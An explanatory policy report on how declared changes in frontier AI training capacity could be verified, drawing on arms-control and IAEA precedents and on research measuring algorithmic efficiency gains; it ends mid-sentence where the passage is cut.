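# Verifying declared changes in frontier AI training capacity

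## Training capacity and the kinds of change that could be declared

A duty to declare changes in AI training capacity would require a state or company (the declaring party) to tell outsiders when it becomes able to train larger or better models, and to prove the change when asked. It would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The idea comes from arms control, where rival states notify each other about weapons and then send inspectors. The verifier, who checks the declaration, could be a rival state, an international body, a regulator or an auditor. The verifier would receive advance notice before a change takes effect, and could also request a demonstration on demand, which shows the change, or the work behind it, at a time the verifier picks.

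Better software can increase what existing chips achieve by as much as a new building full of chips would, without the construction, electricity and cooling that new chips need.

### Training and the FLOP

A large language model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program feeds text through the model in batches, measures how wrong the predictions are, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this across trillions of words. This has traditionally been the most expensive stage. In post-training, developers adjust the same weights further using worked examples, ratings of the model's answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

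Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying and adding numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Analysts usually compare chips by speed with the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and convert them into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, puts the speed of 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

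### Why regulators count compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives technical reasons for verifying compute. Frontier training requires it, and the amount needed has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is located in large data centres that outsiders can find. Chips cannot be copied like code, so a government can withhold them, and their speed is measurable. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

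*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists algorithms and data alongside compute as drivers of AI progress, but observes that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead, but found that electricity has too many other uses and that stored algorithms take up almost no space. Regulators count compute partly because it is the input they can see, which is a good reason to choose it, but the count leaves out algorithms and data.

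Declarations of training compute need rules for what to count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Developers now also use compute for post-training, generating artificial training data, and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes questions about what to count and how to report it as unresolved, such as whether the compute used to generate artificial data belongs to the model later trained on it. Without fixed rules, a declaring party could lower its declared figure by relabelling some of the work.

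### The capacity formula

Training capacity is the most training a party could carry out in a stated period with the chips and software it has. Five quantities determine it:

**effective compute = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency**

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is the number of chips multiplied by their peak rate, their utilisation and the training time. The peak rate is a chip's top arithmetic speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves. No run reaches the full peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

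Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. The parties would choose a reference date and set efficiency at that date to 1. If a later method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the same definition and defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the gain also includes the effect of better training data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of it.

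Take a declaring party with 100,000 chips of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Now leave the chips alone and improve the software. Engineers rewrite the code that passes data between chips, and utilisation rises to 50%, a gain of 1.25 times. They switch the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which many chips process twice as fast, a gain of 2 if the training run tolerates the coarser numbers. Researchers find methods that triple algorithmic efficiency. The gains multiply:

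1.25 × 2 × 3 = 7.5

Effective compute rises to about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the same chips in the same 90 days. A perfect counter of operations would register only 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2.5 times the old figure, because the tripling in algorithmic efficiency adds no operations.

To get the same result from hardware alone, the party would need another 650,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts of power, and gives 10 megawatts as the size above which satellites reliably detect a data centre. The extra chips would draw some 650 megawatts, 65 times that threshold, while the software route would stay well below it.

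These gains are illustrative, but a tripling is plausible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a combined gain of up to 3.5 times from known techniques in experiments on small models. In the same experiments, some techniques made small models worse, and their effect improved only as the models grew, so a gain in algorithmic efficiency measured at one scale may be larger or smaller at another. How fast such gains accumulate across the industry is a separate and much disputed question.

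The choice of unit can also hide a change. The MIRI draft treaty also gives the capacity of its 16 chips as 253,184 trillion FLOP-bits per second, which is the ordinary rate in FLOP/s multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. If a switch to 8-bit training doubled a chip's FLOP/s, a verifier counting in FLOP-bits would see no change, because each number would be half as long.

### Four kinds of change

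The changes that a party might have to declare fall into four kinds, according to which part of the formula they raise.

| Kind of change | What it raises | Trace outside the building |
|---|---|---|
| More or better chips | Number of chips, peak rate | Construction, cooling equipment, power supply, permits, chip sales; less if new chips replace old ones in the same hall |
| Reallocation of existing chips to training | Chips and time given to training | No construction and no purchases; power draw may shift, but is hard to interpret |
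| Software that gets more operations from a chip | Utilisation, or the arithmetic rate through lower precision | None that a verifier could depend on |
| Software that gets more capability from each operation | Algorithmic efficiency | None, until someone publishes the method or a released model gives it away |

Hardware leaves the most evidence, but the record is incomplete. On satellite images, data centres differ from warehouses mainly in their cooling equipment, and permits and company documents supply details. Sales can show who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work in which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, accounted for 15% of the chips.

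Reallocation happens inside a data centre that the verifier may already know about. AI companies use their chips for research and for serving customers as well as for training new models, and they can shift the balance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of what a company might disclose before and after such a shift, in which research to improve capabilities falls from 64% of compute to 19% and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They want companies to move in that direction, away from building stronger models, but a company could also do the reverse, and neither shift would be visible from outside the building. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell what chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption when a well-resourced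 state is trying to mislead the observer. Larsen and Dean rely on company logs and independent auditors instead, as does Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

The two software changes deserve separate rows because a verifier would look for them in different places. Higher utilisation and lower precision change how many operations the chips perform, which a verifier with access to the machines could measure, at least in principle. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post, makes a similar distinction by treating hardware efficiency as a separate factor in effective compute. A gain in algorithmic efficiency produces better results from the same number of operations, so counting operations cannot reveal it.

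The research behind such a gain can also be small. Scher cites an investigation of the algorithmic innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced around half of them with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly one three-hundred-thousandth of the 90-day run in the example above, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But practitioners report that many ideas look good in small experiments and then fail at scale, so serious testing needs bigger runs. This helps a verifier who is already inside the data centre but does little for one outside, since a company with 100,000 declared chips can run its larger tests on those.

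### Capacity and use

An agreement can limit a party's capacity, meaning how much training it could do, or its actual use of that capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a threshold can be set in total compute (FLOP) or processing speed (FLOP/s). The MIRI draft uses both, since it limits the FLOP in a training run and requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Converting speed to total compute requires assumptions about time and utilisation. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could deliver about 5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days and twice that in 180, so a declared capacity means very little without a stated period.

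On a strict reading, reallocation changes how chips are used without changing training capacity, since chips that serve customers today could train a model tomorrow. The exception is chips that are physically prevented from joining large training runs. Scher and Thiergart describe one such barrier, in which chips are arranged in groups of 128 with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to anything outside it. That connection can send out text but is too slow for the constant exchange of data in training. Removing the barrier would add capacity without adding chips. Reallocation belongs among the declarable changes for that reason, and because a rival will care how much training is under way as well as how much is possible.

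Anthropic recently declared a change in use. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has postponed the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of six weeks or more. It is keeping its chips and continuing its smaller-scale research, which its chief executive acknowledges will offset part of the delay. If that research yields better training methods, Anthropic will have more training capacity at the end of the pause than at the start, and a verifier could not detect this increase by confirming the delay.

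### What a verifier has to establish

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain. If a party declares 100,000 chips at one address and inspectors count exactly 100,000 there, the declaration is correct. If the party has another 20,000 chips in an undeclared hall elsewhere, the declaration is also incomplete, and counting chips at the declared address will not reveal them. Those 20,000 chips are covert capacity, as is an undisclosed training method that makes the declared chips more productive.

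Baker and colleagues built their framework around this distinction, starting from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, uses. Organisations would declare the large AI clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four subgoals, two for declared uses of compute and two for undeclared ones:

- **1.A:** the declared uses are accurate, so the party really did the training or other work it claims;
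- **1.B:** the declared uses comply with the rules;
- **2.A:** known clusters have no large undeclared uses;
- **2.B:** there are no large undeclared clusters.

If all four subgoals are met, a large-scale violation is possible only as the sum of small ones. If one fails, the others offer little protection, because a party that wants to cheat will target the subgoal where it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that a regime's chance of detecting a violation is about the same as that of its weakest subgoal. Technical researchers have adopted the scheme. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses 1.A and 2.A and leaves the search for undeclared hardware to others.

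The framework covers large-scale compute, meaning thousands of AI chips working for several months. Declarations of use would include the training code and data, protected by technology that lets a verifier test them without copying them. They would therefore cover a new method once a party used it in a large declared run. But advance notice has to arrive earlier, when the method may exist only as a promising result on eight chips. Neither the declarations of clusters owned nor those of large-scale use would include it at that stage. Baker and colleagues expect more efficient algorithms to make violations easier over time, and suggest rules on compute-intensive algorithmic experiments as one costly way to slow this down.

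A scheme of notices and demonstrations therefore has to be judged separately for new chips, reallocated chips, software that gets more operations from a chip, and software that gets more capability from each operation. Each judgment should cover whether a verifier could confirm that a declared change is real, and whether it could also be confident that the declaring party has left nothing out.

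## How arms control has verified declared changes

From 1988 until 2023, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) told each other about changes in their nuclear forces, often before the changes took effect, and for most of that time they let each other's inspectors check these declarations. Their rules for missiles transfer fairly well to chips. Uranium enrichment is the closer parallel for software, because better centrifuges can multiply the output of an existing enrichment hall and inspectors have had to monitor research as well as equipment.

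### New START's notices, exhibitions and inspections

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It covered long-range weapons: land-based intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the database the two sides shared, which listed the numbers, types and locations of these weapons. Each side then notified the other of changes.

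The notices followed standard forms, which NTI, a Washington non-profit, has published. When a prototype missile appeared, its owner sent the length and diameter of the first stage (the section that fires first), the missile's identifier and its location. A separate form declared a new type of missile and gave technical data and the place and date of an exhibition. There, the other side's inspectors could confirm the declared dimensions and learn to tell the new missile from older ones. Russia held an exhibition in November 2019 for the Avangard, a manoeuvring glide vehicle launched by a missile, about a month before putting the first regiment on duty.

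Short notice periods were workable because a missile takes years to develop and its test flights are hard to hide, so the other party usually knew about it before the notice arrived. START I, the 1991 predecessor to New START, required a party to exhibit a new missile variant between 15 and 30 days after the notice, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Under New START, a party gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory.

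Both treaties needed a rule for when a weapon begins to count. A heavy bomber became subject to New START when its airframe first left the building where it was assembled, a missile when it first left the factory, and a silo when its door was first closed (Atomwaffen A-Z, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). These are all physical events at known places, and satellites can see several of them.

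The parties also had to settle how different a missile must be before it counts as new. START I had several tests, including a 10% change in length or launch weight, or a 5% change in first-stage diameter. An inspector could check length and diameter with a tape measure.

Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. For a deployed missile, the identifier also appeared on or near its launcher, and inspectors had the right to read it, according to the inspection annex published by NTI. They could then compare the weapon with its entry in the database.

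Each side could make ten "Type One" inspections a year, at short notice, at bases with deployed weapons. The inspectors chose one missile and counted the warheads on it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024). The host could cover the warheads to hide their design. If the host claimed that an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could test the claim with a neutron detector. Each side could also make eight "Type Two" inspections a year at sites that held only non-deployed weapons.

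Even if inspectors open only one missile per visit, their chance of detecting cheating grows with repeated visits. If a party has loaded extra warheads onto a tenth of its missiles, a random pick has a 10% chance of finding one of them, and ten independent picks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. The party faces that risk again every year.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Each side can still count the other's silos by satellite, but without inspections neither can count the warheads on a chosen missile. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that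 included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). No successor framework involving China exists (Hilotin, *'No winners in nuclear war'*, 2026). In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

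### Counting rules

Inspectors cannot open every missile, so START I gave each type an agreed number of warheads. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many a particular missile carried. A party that wanted a lower number for a type had to give 30 days' notice. Where a party stored missiles in pieces, each first stage counted as a whole missile of its type, according to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation. Inspectors could therefore work out the agreed warhead total for those missiles by counting first stages.

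New START replaced the agreed number of warheads per missile with the number actually on board, so its inspectors had to look under the nose cone. It kept an agreed number for bombers, counting each as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry as many as 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Both governments knew this figure was wrong but accepted it because they could check it by counting aircraft.

The H100-equivalent is the same sort of value, because it relies on an agreed rating for each type of chip. The rating can be inaccurate for a particular training run and still be useful, as long as nobody can change the chip after it leaves the factory enough to make the rating badly out of date.

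Arms control mostly ignored improvements that didn't change the number of weapons. The United States fitted a new fuze to warheads on its submarine-launched missiles, which made each warhead more likely to explode close enough to a hardened target to destroy it. In 2017 the analysts Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that the fuze had roughly tripled the killing power of the existing missile force. The number of warheads counted under New START stayed the same. The United States and Russia could tolerate this because the limits on numbers still had some value to them. A rule about training capacity would fail at much of its purpose if it allowed a similar improvement to triple that capacity.

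### The Vienna Document and the use of existing forces

The Vienna Document is a set of rules on conventional forces adopted by the OSCE, a security organisation of 57 states in Europe, Asia and North America. Participants exchange information every year on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces (CVCE, 2005, text of an earlier edition). The 2011 edition also requires 42 days' written notice of large military activities, such as exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. The practice of giving notice began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which required 21 days.

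These notices concern the use of forces that already exist, so they resemble a notice that a company is about to move chips from serving customers to training. A government that orders an exercise without warning its own troops is exempt from giving advance notice and need only notify the other states when the exercise begins. Russia used this exemption repeatedly for large "snap" exercises. The exemption makes sense for a true readiness test, but outsiders have trouble telling such a test from an exercise planned for months. They would have the same trouble with a company that said it could not give advance notice because it had found a better training method only yesterday.

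The document also requires a state that introduces a new type of major weapon to show it to the others. Originally, the demonstration had to take place within a year after deployment began. The participating states addressed the timing in the OSCE's *Decision No. 11/10* (2010), and the OSCE notes that the 2011 edition permits a demonstration before formal deployment, mainly so that the host can save money by combining it with other events. Visitors see that the weapon exists and what it looks like, but they have no general right to measure its performance.

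### What the IAEA learns before a plant opens

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. To plan its checks, it needs to know how a plant works before uranium arrives, so its standard safeguards agreement requires states to provide design information. This includes the plant's purpose, location, layout, nominal capacity and expected flow of nuclear material. States must also report relevant modifications early enough for the agency to adjust its procedures. Inspectors visit during and after construction to compare the building with the drawings.

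National law passes the duty on to companies. If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks in writing, its rule *Facility information and verification* requires applicants for a construction permit to fill in the IAEA's design questionnaire and let the agency verify the answers. An AI agreement between states would need similar laws, since companies own most of the relevant data centres.

One of the IAEA's best-known disputes was over when a state must give notice of a new nuclear plant. The original rule required notice at least 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, so a state could build nearly all of it without telling the agency. In 1992 the agency moved the deadline forward to the decision to build. Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old one. In 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant under construction inside a mountain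 at Fordow and argued that it was still within the 180-day deadline. The IAEA replied that a state could not abandon the new rule on its own. Even under the stricter rule, the agency learned of Fordow years after work began, because it depended on Iran to send the notice.

### Uranium enrichment, the closest parallel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors and can fuel a bomb. Power reactors typically use 3–5%, and weapons about 90%. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, and operators connect many machines in groups called cascades to raise the concentration step by step. The work of separation has its own unit, the separative work unit (SWU). A plant's yearly capacity is:

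**capacity = number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year**

Take a hall with 5,000 machines that each deliver 1 SWU a year, roughly the level of Iran's oldest model, the IR-1:

5,000 × 1 = 5,000 SWU a year

Starting from natural uranium, that is about enough for one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material a year. Now replace the machines one for one with a model that delivers 5 SWU:

5,000 × 5 = 25,000 SWU a year

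Capacity in the same hall has risen fivefold, but an inspector who only counted machines would report no change. Similarly, counting only chips would miss a new training method.

Negotiators and inspectors have accounted for differences in machine output in several ways, the simplest of which is to record the model as well as the number. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which has since collapsed, capped the main plant at Natanz at 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for ten years. Because the deal specified the model, the cap also limited the plant's output.

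The deal also restricted research. For ten years Iran could test only four newer centrifuge models with uranium, in small numbers, at a pilot plant that the IAEA visited. It could not accumulate enriched uranium from the tests. The negotiators assumed that Iran would learn from this work, and they tried to limit how quickly it could turn a promising prototype into thousands of working centrifuges.

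Inspectors also tracked centrifuge parts. A centrifuge needs a thin, very strong rotor tube, and some designs join several tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Iran agreed to give the IAEA an inventory of its rotor tubes and bellows, which inspectors could count and number, and to declare the machines that made them. When Iran stopped this monitoring in 2021, the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was producing, and it later said that it could not reconstruct the missing history. A regime that relies on continuous records of chips could have the same problem if monitoring were interrupted.

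The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, requires a state to describe its research on processes such as enrichment even when the work uses no nuclear material. This requirement is probably the best precedent for declaring research on training methods. But the protocol exempts theoretical and basic scientific research, and a new training method can go from theory to use within months, with no manufacturing stage in between.

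Enrichment inspectors can also check a declaration by accounting for uranium, since all the uranium that enters a plant must either leave it or remain inside. They weigh the feed, the enriched product and the depleted remainder, and measure the share of uranium-235 in each. These figures let them calculate how much separative work the plant did without learning how the rotors are built. If the plant did more work than the declared machines could do, the declaration is wrong. Since the early 1980s, operators in several countries have let inspectors into centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice, under procedures that protect the design of the machines.

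Inspectors can also find evidence of undeclared nuclear work by swabbing surfaces for uranium particles altered by human activity. IAEA (2023) records that Iran still had to explain such particles found at three undeclared locations. The particles can reveal work years after a state has removed the equipment, which helps inspectors check whether a declaration is complete, a harder task than confirming what it lists. Inventing an AI training method leaves no comparable physical residue.

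### Telling the SS-20 from the SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty posed a different problem, in which a permitted object could hide a banned one. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy, within three years, all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres (US State Department, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, 1987). This covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a range of 10,500 kilometres and which the Soviet Union planned to station at some former SS-20 bases.

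American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hold an SS-20. The two missiles had very similar first stages. The treaty's exception for such cases applied to a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a banned one, although Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes the stages as identical. Counting warheads was a better way to tell the missiles apart, since an SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 only one.

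The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure that the two sides worked out:

1. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s and measured the fast neutrons coming from the canisters. Their Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
2. On later short-notice visits to converted bases, inspectors measured the outside of the canisters while their hosts watched. Both sides recorded the data.
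3. If a reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50%, the missile passed as one that the treaty did not cover. If it differed by more, the hosts had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the inspectors could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

A 50% margin, useless for most measurements, was acceptable here because inspectors only had to tell whether a canister held one warhead or three, and because the random opening gave them a second check that did not depend on neutrons. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision to address the weapons' nuclear components.

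START I extended the practice and addressed the host's worry that a detector might record more than it should. The annex in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting side to give the host a sample of each main item of equipment before first using it, so that the host could examine or buy it.

This case is useful for AI because inspectors looked for a measurable side effect that differed between what the parties had declared and what they had banned. The benchmark measurement also has to stay valid. The SS-25 changed little in the two years after it was measured in 1989, but a training program that engineers revise every week would constantly need new benchmarks, and the declaring party would supply them.

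### How much checking is enough

Even good measurements leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. According to an article in War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspectors were necessary because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

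In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It went unratified for years, partly because the Reagan administration suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking it. To break the impasse, the two sides agreed in 1987 on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which American monitors measured a Soviet test in Semipalatinsk and Soviet monitors measured an American one in Nevada (The Moscow Times, 2025). The tests took place in 1988, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. The experiment let each side compare measurements taken close to an explosion with its estimates from distant seismometers. Such a demonstration is most useful when it improves the instruments that the verifier will use afterwards, as this one did.

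*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar equipment, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties.

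Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should have its own inspectorate, which would rely first on continuous monitoring of computing and use site visits as a backup. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger a special inspection automatically, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron. The evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from a two-day research event, and the percentages are consistent with 61 bilateral and 38 multilateral mechanisms, which would mean that only 21 had institutional inspectors. The figures show which arrangements negotiators chose but not how often each one caught a violation.

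### What carries over to chips and to software

| Feature of the precedents | Chips | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier on each item | A serial number or tag that inspectors can read | None; anyone with a copy can make more |
| A physical event that starts the count | A chip leaves the factory or enters a data centre | None; the nearest event is first use in a large training run |
| Agreed value for each type | A rating in H100-equivalents | Possible on paper, but the gain varies with scale and soon goes out of date |
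| Design information before opening | Building plans, power supply, planned number of chips | Research plans, though nobody can schedule a discovery |
| Accounting for material | Chips made and sold, compared with chips found | None; using a method does not use it up |
| Signature measurable from outside | Power, heat and construction | None that a verifier could depend on |

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work War on the Rocks discusses, suggest two factors that could explain this pattern. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish a military technology from a civilian one, and the second is how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres lie between the two, since they are large and visible but do many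 kinds of work. Training software is closer to the fermenter, though unlike a fermenter it takes up no physical space.

Agreed values are harder to maintain for AI because it changes quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection protocols of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A chip's rating can stay valid for the life of the chip, but any agreed figure for software would need frequent revision, and the verifier would need data from the declaring party each time.

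The rules on uranium enrichment still offer a partial model, because they tighten as research gets closer to practical use. Basic theory is exempt, process research must be described, and tests with uranium faced limits on where they could take place and on the type and number of centrifuges. For training methods, the closest equivalent to putting uranium into a new centrifuge is a test on a large number of chips. A verifier with access to the data centre could at least see that such a test was under way, and a treaty could require developers to declare a method once they begin testing it at that scale. The rule would miss methods tried only on a handful of chips and large tests on chips that the verifier did not know about.

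## How much software adds to training capacity, and how it is measured

A party that declares a better training method would also have to state how much the method adds to its capacity. Researchers have measured such gains, mostly as a yearly rate for the whole industry, and their central estimates range from about 2 to about 60 times a year. Part of the spread comes from limited data and the rest from choices about what to compare. A declaring party would face the same choices.

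### Comparing an old method with a new one

To measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency, researchers train an old method and a new one to the same performance, then divide the compute used by the old method by the compute used by the new one. They call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that in 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold.

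A language model's performance usually means either its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, or its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Loss depends on the text used to measure it, so it is a poor guide to whether one training dataset is better than another.

To learn which improvements matter, researchers remove them one at a time and measure how much more compute training then needs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this with a small Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Most of the changes it tested made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced, but the model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. A party that declared each of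 these improvements separately would have overstated its total gain nearly threefold, even if each figure was accurate.

### The choice of test

The measured gain from a new method depends on the performance threshold used for the comparison. An old method can reach a low threshold with a little extra compute, so the gain looks modest, but it may need an enormous amount to reach a high threshold, which makes the measured gain huge. Epoch AI raised this objection to the AlexNet result.

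The measured gain also depends on the subject of the test. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and separated the effect of compute from that of better methods. Progress shared across the industry raised efficiency over the period by a factor of 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by a factor of 11 on a set of hard mathematics problems.

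*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, using about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematics, the highest typical scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. Because the measured gain depends on the benchmark, a company that wanted to declare a small gain could probably find a benchmark to support it.

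Gains from training data are hard to measure when the data come from another model, because the result depends on whether that model's training compute is counted. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute. That is a more than 30-fold gain if only DistilBERT's compute is counted, but the gain disappears if BERT's is included. Distillation mainly helps a developer match an existing model with less compute, rather than surpass it. It is therefore clearly a gain in capacity for a verifier worried about the spread of known capabilities, but it may count for very little for one watching the most advanced developer.

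Later training stages are even harder to include because developers publish little about how much compute these stages use. Reasoning models receive extra training to work through a problem at length before answering. On some benchmarks, this gave an early improvement equivalent to using about 10 times more pre-training compute. But reasoning models also need much more compute each time someone uses them, and a declaration covering only training would include the improvement without this added compute.

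### Gains that grow with scale

The same method can also produce different gains at different scales. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the standard historical study, estimated that training methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested at small scale accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding published estimates for changes they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

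They therefore trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy threshold, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated both curves to about 10²² FLOP, the size of a typical large training run in 2023, where switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer made training 352 times more efficient. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data, multiplied that gain by 3.7 at the same scale. Everything else they counted multiplied it by another 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360.

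On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer accounts for 72% of this total. The 2024 study put its share at about 20%. The disagreement matters for advance notice because a company that had tested the Transformer on a small cluster could have honestly declared an eightfold gain, although the gain in a large run would have been in the hundreds.

These experiments are small for such a large claim. The biggest Transformer had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation reaches training runs more than 10,000 times larger than any in the experiments. The LSTM might also have done better with better tuning. Epoch AI accepts that scale probably matters but still attributes much of the progress to better data, because models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

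*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their runs kept getting larger. If so, a limit on compute might lead them to look for methods that work well in small runs instead.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models and estimated a gain of about 3 times a year in pre-training. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. One of its authors, writing for Epoch AI, has since called that assumption "clearly false" and acknowledged that it could bias the result considerably in either direction.

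Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid relying on a single test. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed every model on one scale of capability. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

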